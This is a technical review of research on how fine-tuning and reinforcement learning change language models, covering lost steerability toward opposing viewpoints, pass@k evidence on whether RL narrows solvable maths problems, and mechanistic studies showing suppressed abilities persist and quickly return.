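Models lost much less of their ability to argue for the other side in their own words than to choose its answers in a multiple-choice test. The experimenters removed the answer options and had another language model rate each written answer from 1 to 7, where 7 meant it fully took the requested side and 4 meant it leaned neither way. When told to take the side opposed to its training, Llama-3.1 averaged 6.28 before training and 5.12 afterwards. At one late checkpoint, it passed the multiple-choice test on only 0.7% of questions, but its written answers still averaged 4.89, slightly on the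 requested side. GPT-4.1 mini's written answers remained steerable until the last two checkpoints. The multiple-choice scores therefore overstate the loss in written answers, although these also became less steerable as training continued.

### How the strength of training matters

The DPO runs separate the two effects most clearly. The experimenters varied β, the weight on staying close to the starting model, from 2 down to 0.05. GPT-4.1 mini's default collapsed almost completely at every setting, but its steerability stayed above 80% at a β of 2 and fell below 25% at 0.05. Models with nearly the same default behaviour can therefore differ greatly in how well they follow instructions to depart from it.

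The RLHF runs on Llama-3.1 are harder to interpret. The models chose the trained side by default on 52% of questions when the penalty, β, was 0.2, and on about 90% or more at most of the settings from 0.02 down. Multiple-choice steerability declined at every setting, and faster when the penalty was weaker. Dissent among the simulated annotators made little difference unless they were almost evenly split. At the weakest penalty, the models chose the trained side by default on 92% of questions when the annotators were unanimous, 93% when a quarter of them dissented, and 70% when 45% did.

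In written answers, however, models trained under a strong penalty were among the least steerable. The average score was 4.31 at a β of 0.1, compared with 5.38 at 0.001. A likely reason is that the experimenters rescaled the model's probabilities to the two answer options before applying the penalty, so it covered only the relative odds of those two. At a β of 0.1, the trained models gave the two answer letters a combined probability of only 13%, so their output had changed a great deal in ways the penalty didn't measure. The loss of steerability in writing tracked the length of training, not the strength of the penalty. An ordinary KL penalty on whole replies might have protected steerability better.

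### Telling "cannot" from "will not"

A model may fail to follow a principle because it can't identify which answer the principle calls for, or because it can but gives its usual answer anyway. To distinguish these cases, Dierking and colleagues used a recognition test. They gave the model the same principle, question and answers, but asked which answer fits the principle better and specified that they were not asking for the model's own preference. A model passes if it picks the correct answer under each of two opposing principles. If it passes this test but fails the steering test, that suggests it can identify the answer the principle calls for but doesn't give it. Failing both suggests that it can't identify that answer.

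Most failures were of the "cannot" kind. In Llama-3.1, recognition fell from 76% to 11% during supervised fine-tuning, and the model failed the recognition test on most of the questions where steering failed. On a smaller set of questions, it recognised the right answer but didn't give it when told to.

The models probably still understood the opposing values. A score of 11% is worse than guessing, which means that on most questions the model gave the same answer for both principles. It may have stopped understanding the principles, or the presence of two answer options may have become enough to trigger the trained response. The written answers favour the second explanation, since a model has to understand a principle at least roughly to argue for it.

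The recognition test may also measure something other than the understanding that steering requires. The experimenters repeated the supervised runs on 719 political questions from Pew Research Center surveys, on which most very liberal Democrats and most very conservative Republicans gave opposite answers. Before training, the model recognised both groups' answers on only 13% of the test questions but could follow both on 46%. One-sided training then raised recognition to 33% and lowered steerability to 31%. The close link between the two scores on CDEval may therefore depend on that dataset or on the wording of its prompts.

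### Recognition tuning

The experimenters tested whether restoring recognition would also restore steerability. They further trained the twelve Llama-3.1 models whose defaults had collapsed, using only recognition questions. These asked about both sides and reused the original training questions, 219 to 254 per dimension.

| Llama-3.1, average of twelve runs | Before training | After one-sided training | After recognition tuning |
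|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Steerable to both sides | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognises both sides' answers | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Written answers, score for following instructions | 6.28 | 5.85 | 6.63 |

The first figure is 50% because each dimension has one run towards each end. The last row averages the results for instructions away from the trained side and instructions towards it, which the models always followed well.

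Recognition and steerability both passed 90% after a small number of updates. The full tuning run lasted roughly 2,600 to 3,000 updates of one question each, which was longer than the training that had caused the damage. Steerability on family questions also recovered, to 93%, although neither round of training had included any. The default mostly held, but in the run trained towards short-term thinking, the model's rate of choosing the trained side fell to 35%.

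Of the three tests, the models failed the prompting test, at least for multiple-choice questions and the instruction the experimenters used, but then passed the retraining test. The instruction was emphatic but included no worked examples of the other viewpoint, so a longer prompt might have worked. If training had erased what the opposing sides stand for, retraining on a couple of hundred questions about other subjects probably would not have restored that knowledge so generally. It seems more likely that the models still had the knowledge but no longer tended to use a stated principle to choose between answers.

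The tuning may also have taught the models something new. Dierking and colleagues acknowledge that the recognition and steering prompts are worded alike, so practice on one could have directly improved performance on the other. The repaired models also did better than the originals, whereas a pure repair would only have restored the original level. Steerability ended at 95% on CDEval, compared with 88% before any training, and at 66% on the political questions, compared with 46%. The study has no control that would separate relearning from new learning, such as the original model trained on the same recognition questions.

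Two technical problems make the exact percentages less certain. First, training used whole sentences as answers, while the tests measured the probabilities of the letters A and B. Seven of the twelve repaired models put less than 20% of their probability on those letters, though steerability still averaged 95% in the five that put at least half of their probability there. Second, the experimenters ran each configuration only once, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary by chance.

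Even if part of the recovery was new learning, the experiment shows that a developer can change how a model responds to instructions while leaving its default behaviour largely unchanged, so a model can have a strong default and still behave differently when instructed.

### Setting how often each viewpoint appears

Dierking and colleagues also propose a way to prevent default collapse during training. The developer chooses a target distribution over viewpoints, and the training objective adds a second penalty for straying from it. If p(s) is the share of answers that would express viewpoint s under ordinary RLHF, and q(s) is the target share, the new optimum is proportional to

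p(s)^(1−α) q(s)^α

where α runs from 0 to 1 and rises with the weight of the new penalty relative to the KL penalty. Suppose that ordinary RLHF would leave a minority view in 1% of answers and the target is 50%. With equal weights, α is one half and the minority view appears in about 9% of answers. Among answers that express the same viewpoint, the relative probabilities are those of ordinary RLHF.

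The practical version, stance-distribution matching, uses a language model to judge which viewpoint each sampled answer takes. In a preliminary test, the experimenters rewarded competitive answers while targeting an even spread of views on hierarchy. The model's default probability of choosing the competitive answer rose from 43% to 97%, and its divergence from the target on hierarchy fell from 0.58 to 0.24. The method controls how often viewpoints appear by default, but does not guarantee that a model will adopt one on request.

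### Examples that reveal a task and examples that override a habit

Developers seldom train an assistant on only one side of one disagreement, and their data normally includes many examples of following instructions. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) looked for steerability loss in ordinary released models by comparing the base and fine-tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B.

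They distinguish two uses of examples in a prompt. In capability elicitation, the examples show which task to perform. A few English sentences with French translations, for instance, show that the task is translation, and the right translation of the next sentence doesn't depend on who supplied them. In the second use, the examples might be one person's survey answers, and the model has to infer that person's views rather than default to a typical or correct answer. They use the term in-context steerability only for this second use, which is narrower than following any instruction about viewpoint.

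To measure it, they collected more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources, including individuals' film ratings, moral judgments, poems and random draws from statistical distributions. Each prompt contained a description and some examples. The experimenters recorded the probability the model gave to the next real answer and, where the options were fixed, whether its top choice was right. They tried three prompt formats on the fine-tuned models and kept the best one for each.

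Fine-tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 comparisons, made no significant difference in 33 and raised it in 7. Two of the seven improvements were in predicting which chatbot reply a person would prefer, which is close to what developers train assistants for. On eight standard tests of general ability, accuracy rose in 8 cases, stayed level in 13 and fell in 2. Both sets of counts are one short of the totals Sorensen and colleagues give, which are 76 and 24. The 76 may be a slip, since their likelihood results for fixed-option tasks cover 75 comparisons. One missing comparison in each set couldn't change the contrast between the two sets.

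In one test task, a model predicts a person's answers to the World Values Survey from up to 21 of that person's other answers. Gemma's accuracy was only slightly lower in the fine-tuned version (40.4%) than in the base version (42.1%). But the geometric mean of the probability it gave to the person's real answer fell from about 22% to under 2%, because the fine-tuned model was far too confident in its choices. Like the narrower distributions behind mode collapse, this overconfidence hurts the likelihood score much more than the accuracy. For single-letter answers like these, a higher temperature would remove some of it without changing the weights.

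Developers' methods also seem to matter. The fine-tuned versions of Gemma and Qwen were worse calibrated than their base models on all five multiple-choice test tasks, meaning their stated probabilities matched their success rates less closely. Llama's fine-tuned version was better calibrated than its base model on four of the five.

Sorensen and colleagues offer three possible causes without testing them: default tendencies too strong for examples to override, too much training on tasks with one right answer, and overfitting to particular benchmarks. Goyal and colleagues, cited by Dierking and colleagues, found that when a prompt contradicts a fact the model has memorised, the model's reliance on the prompt first rises and then falls during instruction tuning. This fits the first two causes. Instruction tuning apparently teaches a model to use its prompt early on, then weakens that tendency.

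### What spectrum tuning restores

Spectrum tuning is a form of supervised fine-tuning on this kind of data. Each training sequence contains a task description followed by many examples in random order, and the model learns to predict only the outputs. The model has only the description when it predicts the first output, so its best prediction is to spread probability over all valid answers in the right proportions. It predicts later outputs best by adjusting to the examples it has already seen. A fifth of the sequences have no description, so the model has to work out the task from the examples alone. The model goes through the data only once, which discourages it from memorising individual answers.

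Sorensen and colleagues normally applied this training to base models, but they also tried it on the fine-tuned versions, which tests most directly whether steerability was permanently lost. In the table below, the first three rows give results relative to a base model with spectrum tuning, and lower loss is better. The last two rows give the number of different valid answers among 100 samples on 22 simple tasks, such as naming a US state. All figures are averages over the three model families, and all tests use data sources absent from the training.

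| | Base | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, then spectrum-tuned | Base, then spectrum-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on multiple-choice answers | 1.19 | 2.62 | 1.08 | 1.00 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice answers | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| Loss on free-text answers | 1.00 | 1.30 | 1.05 | 1.00 |
| Different valid answers, description only | 5.8 | 11.7 | 33.4 | 36.7 |
| Different valid answers, description and three examples | 44.2 | 20.7 | 45.2 | 49.2 |

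Spectrum tuning brought the fine-tuned models back to about the level of their base models or better on every measure except free-text loss, where it closed most of the gap. The main experiments used 38,800 sequences in batches of 2,048, or about 19 updates. That is much more data than recognition tuning needed, but very little compared with pretraining. Base models already adapt well to examples, and spectrum tuning seldom improved their accuracy, so most of what the fine-tuned models regained was probably an ability they had before. The tuned models also gave many more valid answers when prompted with only a description. Base models often fail at this, so the tuning also taught the models what the prompt required.

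Recovering this flexibility may make a model somewhat less useful as an assistant. On a test of following precise instructions, base Gemma with spectrum tuning scored 41%, about the same as the plain base model and half the score of the ordinary fine-tuned version. Sorensen and colleagues don't report how well the fine-tuned models kept their assistant skills after spectrum tuning. They think that giving the best single answer and covering all answers well may conflict so deeply that users will need a separate model for each.

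### Imitating an author

Prose style is a harder test than choosing between two answers, because a model has to depart from its default in every sentence. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) reports a blind comparison of passages in which expert human writers and AI models imitated the same authors. When the models had only a prompt, 28 readers with graduate training in writing preferred the human passages. After the experimenters fine-tuned ChatGPT on an author's complete works, readers with the same kind of training preferred the AI's passages. The odds ratio in favour of the AI was 8.16 for fidelity to the author's style and 1.87 for quality of writing, where 1 would mean no preference.

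AI-detection software flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. So asking the model to write like a particular author left most of the assistant's recognisable habits in place, including frequent clichés, and fine-tuning removed them. According to a statistical analysis in the same study, the loss of these habits explains the change in readers' preferences.

Prompting and fine-tuning supplied very different amounts of information, so this result doesn't prove that the assistant's style overrides any prompt. A person who had read one excerpt would also imitate an author less well than a person who had read every book. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports a closely similar experiment with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The experimenters turned the instructions for the human writers into long prompts for all three models, and fine-tuned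 GPT-4o on books by 30 living authors. On average, fine-tuning used 583 times as many tokens as prompting.

Lack of information probably explains some of the prompted models' weakness in capturing each author's voice. It explains the clichés less well, because a model doesn't need an author's complete works to identify a cliché, and fine-tuning on very different authors removed the same habits. The persistence of clichés looks more like the loss of steerability in the multiple-choice experiments, where models kept to a trained default despite explicit instructions until a different kind of training weakened that default. But neither experiment tested a base model with the same prompts, which would show how much of the failure was due to the original fine-tuning. The prompted models also date from 2024, so the results apply to those models and prompts and don't establish a general limit on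 prompting.

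## Whether reinforcement learning narrows the problems a model can solve

Maths answers are easier to grade than viewpoints or prose styles because they are right or wrong, so researchers can check which problems a model solves before and after fine-tuning. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that reinforcement learning on such problems gives a model no reasoning ability that its base model lacked, and that the trained model fails on some problems the base model can solve.

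Experiments from 2026 suggest that reinforcement learning often narrows the range of problems a model can solve when the training is on maths, but that it doesn't always do so. After training, the models in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) solved within 16 attempts some problems that they had rarely or never solved in 1,024 attempts before. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that a model can learn to solve some problems and lose the ability to solve others in the same training run. The total number it can solve can therefore fall even as it learns to solve new ones.

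### Learning only from sampled answers

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes several answers to each problem, say eight, and a program gives each one a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A popular algorithm called GRPO calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It then adjusts the model's weights to make answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely.

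If one answer in eight is right, its advantage is about 2.6 and each wrong answer's is about −0.4. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. A solution the model never samples can't earn a reward. If the model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average, a group of eight contains a right answer less than 1% of the time, and it would take 87 such groups to have an even chance of getting one.

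The model can still get better at such a problem indirectly, because it uses the same weights for every problem and training on easier ones may teach it the steps. For the same reason, training on some problems can make it worse at others. The formula for the optimum under a KL penalty doesn't predict this damage. With rewards of 1 and 0, it multiplies the odds of a right answer by exp(1/β) on every problem, so at β = 0.1 a success rate of 1% would rise above 99%. A perfectly optimised model could therefore still solve every problem that its base model could. If a real model can no longer solve some of them, training has done something other than reweight the answers to each problem separately.

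### Pass@k

If a single sampled answer is right with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent answers is right is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Researchers average this over a set of problems. Suppose the set contains two problems, A and B. The base model solves A with probability 0.1 and B with probability 0.01, while the trained model solves A with probability 0.9 and never solves B.

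| Attempts per problem (k) | Base model's average | Trained model's average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 18 | 51% | 50% |
| 512 | 99.7% | 50% |

With one attempt per problem, the trained model is about eight times as accurate as the base model. The base model overtakes it at k = 18 attempts, because with that many tries it usually solves A and sometimes solves B. A crossing like this shows that training made the model more reliable on some problems and less reliable on others.

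### Evidence that training loses problems

Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. For mathematics they used the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and of Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. For the other two subjects they started from models that already had some fine-tuning. The trained models did better with few attempts per problem, but the starting models overtook them once the number of attempts, k, reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of technical problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at k = 128.

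The lists of solved problems show the same pattern. The 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. After training it solved 19, all among the original 23. In one set of about 50 consecutive programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained one solved 20, including only one that the starting model had not solved.

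The losses grew with training. Over 450 steps, single-attempt accuracy on held-out maths problems rose from 10.2% to 28.3%, while pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 63.9%. Less than a point of that fall came in the first 150 steps. Yue and colleagues also compared six reinforcement learning algorithms, and three of them matched or very slightly exceeded the base model's pass@256. So heavy training seems to cause most of the loss. Adding a small KL penalty left single-attempt accuracy about the same but made pass@128 much worse, although such a penalty might be expected to preserve the base model's range.

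Less varied answers explain only part of the loss. When the trained model's temperature was raised until its output was as random as the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. The base model also gave the trained model's solutions high probability, which suggests that it could easily have generated them, but this result comes from only two problems.

Other kinds of fine-tuning did not have this limit. For example, a model trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger system, beat its base model at every k. The dispute is therefore about what a model can learn from its own attempts.

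*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared which maths questions models could solve before and after reinforcement learning, with up to 8,192 attempts at each question. Every model tested lost more questions than it gained. In one training run on olympiad problems, the model had gained 13 questions and lost 22 at step 30, and had gained 5 and lost 61 by step 300. Chance accounts for some of these changes, since a question that a model solves about once in 256 attempts may be solved in one 256-attempt test and missed in the next, even without training. But chance should produce gains as often as losses, so it can't explain the imbalance.

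Supervised fine-tuning on the same problems did better than reinforcement learning when the models had many attempts at each problem. On the Minerva benchmark, the model trained with reinforcement learning led 41% to 36% with one attempt, but the supervised model led 67% to 55% with 256 attempts.

*Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models* (2026) reports a similar limit in physics. Reinforcement learning improved accuracy on held-out problems, but it rarely enabled the model to solve the kinds of problem that the base model never solved in 64 attempts. Neither a different reward nor more training changed this.

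### Similar gains without training

If reinforcement learning mostly concentrates probability on answers that the base model already favours, sampling differently from the base model might achieve the same result. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) tests this by drawing answers from the power distribution, which gives each complete answer y a probability proportional to p(y)^α, where p(y) is its probability under the base model and α is greater than 1. Annotators' preference for familiar text has the same mathematical effect on open-ended answers, where that effect is usually unwelcome.

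*Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (2026) explains that sampling from the power distribution differs from lowering the temperature, because temperature acts on one token at a time. Suppose a model opens a solution with "Let" 60% of the time and then chooses evenly among ten continuations, so each full answer has a probability of 6%. The other 40% of the time, it opens with "Since" and always continues the same way. Halving the temperature squares the probabilities of the opening words and rescales them, which raises "Let" to 69%. The corresponding power distribution squares and rescales the probabilities of the full answers instead, which raises the "Since" answer to 82% because it was far more probable than any one of the other ten.

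Karan and Du use a standard statistical method to approximate the power distribution, because calculating it exactly would require a sum over all possible answers. The program takes a complete answer, discards everything after some point and has the model write a new ending. It then keeps or rejects the new version at random, and is more likely to keep a version to which the model assigns a higher overall probability. After many rounds, the current answer is roughly a random sample from the power distribution.

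Without training or an answer checker, this method made a base model about as accurate in single answers as a leading reinforcement learning method, and sometimes more accurate. This is strong evidence that ordinary sampling understates a base model's ability. Reinforcement learning may still add something on the hardest problems, because two methods with the same average accuracy can solve different problems. The method is slow because the program must rewrite each answer many times. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a version that is 7 to 40 times faster with comparable accuracy.

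*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school-level maths problems, selected because a small model got them wrong at temperature zero before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The untrained model solved all 29 when allowed 64 attempts at each, and a single random attempt was right 23.5% of the time. On these problems, reinforcement learning appears to teach the model something new only if each model is tested on one answer per problem.

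### Right answers from wrong reasoning

When k is large, a model can score well through lucky guesses. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 64% chance of guessing correctly at least once in 1,024 attempts. A base model can do better than that without solving the problem if its flawed reasoning still leads to plausible numbers.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore proposed a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. It counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought, the written reasoning before the answer, are correct. They compared the base version of Qwen2.5 32B with a version trained by reinforcement learning. Another language model judged each chain of thought several times, and they reported results under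 lenient, majority and strict rules for combining its verdicts.

The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, as Yue and colleagues had found. On the stricter measure, the trained model led on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The 2025 result is more convincing because the base model's training data predates those problems, so the model can't have memorised them. The two models differed little on two easier sets, and training brought no improvement on Minerva. Wen and colleagues suggest this is because Minerva includes many physics problems and free-form answers, whereas the training problems were all mathematics with whole-number answers.

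They also argue that rewarding only right answers should improve reasoning. Suppose correct reasoning reaches the right answer 90% of the time and flawed reasoning 20%. In a large group, answers with correct reasoning will then have an above-average reward, so GRPO will make correct reasoning more common even though the program never checks it. The argument fails where flawed reasoning reaches the right answer just as often. It also shows only that correct reasoning becomes more frequent, which Yue and colleagues don't deny.

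Guessing doesn't explain all of the original result. Yue and colleagues read each model's solutions to the hardest school-level problems it had solved. The base model had at least one properly reasoned solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of its 25. On the hardest AIME problems, the base model had one for 5 of 6 and the trained model for 4 of 6. The curves also crossed for programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests.

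The two groups used several of the same problem sets, and both tested the same 32-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024 before and after training. They checked the reasoning differently. Wen and colleagues checked far more solutions, but they used a model as the judge, which can make mistakes, and over a thousand attempts even a small rate of wrong approvals adds up. Yue and colleagues read solutions by hand, which is more reliable, but they covered only a few dozen problems, and the AIME solutions they read came from a smaller model.

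### Longer training

ProRL (Liu et al., 2025) is the best-known attempt to push past the starting model's limits. It trains for much longer than usual on a wide range of tasks. To keep the model exploring, it penalises KL divergence from a reference model, which it periodically resets. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that ProRL steadily extended what the model could solve on some difficult programming tasks and unfamiliar puzzles, while its gains on others levelled off.

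Wu and colleagues, who included four of ProRL's eight authors, retested ProRL's models. The second version solved 48 questions that its starting model failed at every attempt, but failed 175 that the starting model had solved. Both models solved another 2,388. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, training raised single-attempt accuracy from 12% to 96%, but with 2,048 attempts both models solved every puzzle. On puzzles about counting animals' legs, the trained model scored 28% with one attempt, compared with 4% for the starting model, but with 1,024 attempts it scored 30%, compared with 40%. On three other kinds of puzzle, the first version of ProRL kept its lead at every number of attempts tested. Long training can therefore enable a model to solve new problems, but so far models have lost the ability to solve more problems than they have gained.

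*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* argues that the total hides real gains. In its experiments, a noticeable share of the problems that the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training. Training only on problems with no right answer in eight initial attempts raised pass@256 above the starting model's on difficult tests.

Some problems may count as newly solved only because of luck. A model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts will fail 256 in a row 60% of the time, and could then succeed on a retest without any training. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) measured such an effect on eight problems that one method solved and that both the base model and the trained model failed in 16 attempts. The method's success rate on these problems was 9.4% in the attempts used to select them, but only 3.6% over 256 attempts.

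Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, offer an explanation for the conflicting results. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, with the most common digit appearing about 16 times as often as the rarest, and then applied GRPO. More training on the common digits narrowed what the network could recognise. Training on the rare ones widened it at first, then narrowed it as the network forgot the common ones. A network that started from random weights did not show this narrowing.

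They report the same trade-off in language models, where training on hard problems does most to widen the range of problems a model can solve, but prolonged training on them damages performance on easy ones. Base models already solve many problems in mathematics and programming, so losses there can hide the gains, whereas they have little ability to lose on unfamiliar puzzles. This fits the ProRL results fairly well, although some of the evidence comes from digit recognition, which is very different from writing a proof.

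### New skills from old ones

Reinforcement learning can also make a model better at individual steps, which lets it reach whole solutions it never sampled before training. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that success probabilities multiply along a chain of reasoning. If a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it solves the problem about once in a million attempts. If practice on shorter problems raises the success rate per step to 90%, it solves the long problem about 12% of the time. The base model could already do every step, but it would not have produced the whole solution in any realistic number of attempts.

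A model may need to learn how to combine skills it already has. Yuan and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model that could apply two functions separately learned, through reinforcement learning, to apply one to the result of the other. Abdulsalam and colleagues objected that a large model's pretraining data may already contain such combinations, so they built a setting where they controlled the pretraining.

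In one study, researchers trained a small transformer from scratch on an artificial grammar of 20 symbols. One rule might turn b into dff, and the model learned to apply such rules in both directions, one step at a time. For reinforcement learning, they gave it a long string to reduce to a single symbol and rewarded it only if the final symbol was right. On harder problems, the step-by-step solution exceeded the 256-token limit, so the model had to find valid shortcuts that merged several steps. If ae reduces to c and bc reduces to a, for example, the model can turn bae straight into a. The pretraining data contained no such shortcuts.

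The pretrained model solved none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels in 1,024 attempts each, but after training with GRPO it could solve problems at those levels within 16 attempts. Because the grammar's rules were known, the experimenters could check every step, and they found that valid shortcuts gradually replaced single steps. Training the model to imitate its own successful answers improved it faster at first, but progress then stalled. This method reinforced the invalid steps in those answers along with the valid ones, while GRPO made steps less likely if they were more common in failed answers than in successful ones.

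A version of Qwen3-4B did something similar on logic circuits. After reinforcement learning, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 problems at each of four difficulty levels within 16 attempts, while the starting model rarely solved any in 1,024. The trained model also used a shortcut on 7 of the 9 circuits where it applied, though no training problem had required it.

This is the clearest evidence against the claim that reinforcement learning only reweights complete solutions. But the token limit sharpens the contrast, because with more tokens the starting models might have solved some of these problems one step at a time. The result also depended on the pretraining data. When reductions were just as frequent but seldom followed one another, the model didn't learn shortcuts reliably.

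Other experiments also find that reinforcement learning needs some existing ability to build on. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning on problems with three to five linked parts worked only if earlier supervised training had included some two-part problems, not just the separate skills. *OMEGA* (2025) found that models trained on two mathematical skills separately usually failed when a problem needed both. But in *Composition-RL* (2026), training on two-part problems raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on three-part ones from 40% to 69%. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) found that models trained on a number puzzle reused sub-calculations in arrangements they had never practised, though some arrangements stayed difficult. Reinforcement learning seems much better at extending combinations that a model can already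 make occasionally than at creating them from scratch.

### What a thousand attempts measure

One correct answer in 1,024 attempts may reflect a rare ability or chance. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would solve any problem given enough attempts. The number of attempts per problem, k, sets the lowest success rate that a test is likely to detect, so when a paper reports that a model "never" solves a problem, it means the rate was too low for that test to detect. A model that fails 1,024 times in a row could still have a success rate of up to about 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level. After 8,192 failures, the rate could still be up to about 0.04%.

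The same applies to problems that training seems to remove. If training cuts a model's success rate from 1 in 500 to 1 in 50,000, pass@1,024 falls from 87% to 2%. The hundredfold drop in success rate matters in practice, but the model can still produce a right answer.

Success at large k is weaker evidence of ability when a model could easily succeed by luck. If a program passes thorough tests, or an answer comes with sound reasoning, one success in a thousand attempts is good evidence that the model can solve the problem, though unreliably. It is weak evidence if the answer is just a three-digit number, because the model could have guessed it. Yue and colleagues partly corrected for guessing by asking the base model for AIME answers without any reasoning and removing the problems it occasionally got right. On the remaining 18 problems, the base model still overtook the trained one at large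 k.

A model's rare successes are useful only to someone who can recognise them. A programmer with good tests can generate a thousand programs and keep the one that works, but a student with a single question can't tell which of a thousand answers is right. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) therefore warns that reinforcement learning can improve a model's score on a single attempt while making the model worse for systems that search through many attempts.

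Pass@k is also measured with the prompt and weights fixed, so a fall in it can't show whether the model has lost the underlying skill. A worked example or a little retraining might let it solve a problem it now fails. Yue and colleagues left worked examples out of their prompts to keep the comparison fair, so their results don't show how many of these problems the model could solve with a better prompt.

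## What fine-tuning changes inside the network, and how little brings a behaviour back

A model that fails a problem a thousand times may still have the skill it needs in its weights. Researchers can look for that skill in the network's activations, or train the network a little more and measure how quickly the skill returns. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) did both in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*. They used small networks whose abilities they had built in themselves, so they knew exactly which abilities fine-tuning could destroy.

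### Counting letters

Jain and colleagues trained a transformer with about 3 million parameters on strings of letters from an artificial grammar. Among other tasks, it learned to count how often a given letter occurred. In one version of the experiment, 99.9% of the counting questions were about the letter a and 0.1% about b. They then fine-tuned the network to count only b's, using strings that always had exactly one more b than a. The network could answer every fine-tuning question correctly by counting the a's as before and adding one.

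It evidently learned this shortcut, because afterwards it counted b's correctly only in strings that followed the pattern. It also soon began to answer questions about a's incorrectly. Anyone who saw only its output would have concluded that it had lost the ability to count a's.

The fine-tuned network's activations still contained the count of a's. Jain and colleagues trained linear probes, classifiers that take weighted sums of a layer's activations, to predict the count after each of the network's six blocks. In most conditions the probes worked about as well as on the original network. They did worse only when fine-tuning used the higher of two learning rates and questions about b had been rare in pretraining.

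The researchers then used gradients to estimate which neurons interfered most with counting a's. At the lower learning rate, setting just 5 to 15 of these neurons to zero restored much of the old ability and made the network correspondingly worse at counting b's. Jain and colleagues infer that fine-tuning had added what they call a wrapper. If f(x) is the number of a's in string x, the fine-tuned network still computes f(x) but outputs g(f(x)), where g is a small, local adjustment such as adding one, so removing g lets the network output f(x) again.

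Changing the prompt could also bring back the original behaviour. In one variation, pretraining used three markers to introduce counting questions, and the second and third appeared only with the letter a. After fine-tuning on b's with the first marker, the network could no longer count a's after that marker. It still counted them perfectly after either of the other two, provided that questions about b had been common enough in pretraining.

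The researchers also used Tracr, a software library that converts a short program directly into a transformer's weights, so that they could be certain how each network solved its task. One network counted the a's in a string, and another found the fifth-largest letter. The researchers fine-tuned each on a similar task, such as counting a different letter or finding a different rank, and report results consistent with the grammar experiments. After the counting network had learned to report the number of b's, its attention maps, which show the positions in the text that it draws on, still centred on the a's. They changed only when the learning rate was higher and the data offered no shortcut.

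Relearning was faster than learning from scratch, though by less than the paper's phrase "only a few gradient steps" suggests. The network could count a's again after 100 to 1,000 updates if b had been common in pretraining, but needed about 3,000 if b had been rare. A control network that had learned to count b's but never a's needed about 4,500, and learned to count a's only at the higher learning rate. The old ability therefore reduced the number of updates by about a third in the rare-b condition, where the evidence for a wrapper is clearest. The probes and the pruning are stronger evidence there than the speed of relearning.

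Jain and colleagues also deliberately tried to destroy the ability by training the network to give the number of b's when asked for the number of a's. Retraining then restored the correct count about as quickly as it did after ordinary fine-tuning.

### From counters to children's stories

The training data in the counting experiments favoured a solution that reused the old ability almost unchanged, which made a wrapper likely. The experiments show that fine-tuning can leave an ability intact when that is the easiest way to fit the new data. Teaching an assistant to be polite may be similar, since a model can stop sneering without losing what it knows about sneering. But nobody designed the politeness data to favour that solution, so the comparison is only an analogy.

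Jain and colleagues count a network as having an ability if, for every input of the right kind, a linear readout from some layer gives the right answer. Under this definition, a network can have an ability that no prompt will bring out.

For a more realistic test, they pretrained models with 91 million parameters to write short children's stories with features that the prompt requested, such as dialogue or a plot twist. They used several methods to fine-tune the models not to write twists, then trained them to write twists again. A control model had never seen a story with a twist. The table shows results for the fine-tuning method that suppressed twists best, at the higher of two learning rates.

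| Updates of retraining | Stories with a twist, model that had unlearned twists | Stories with a twist, control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% |

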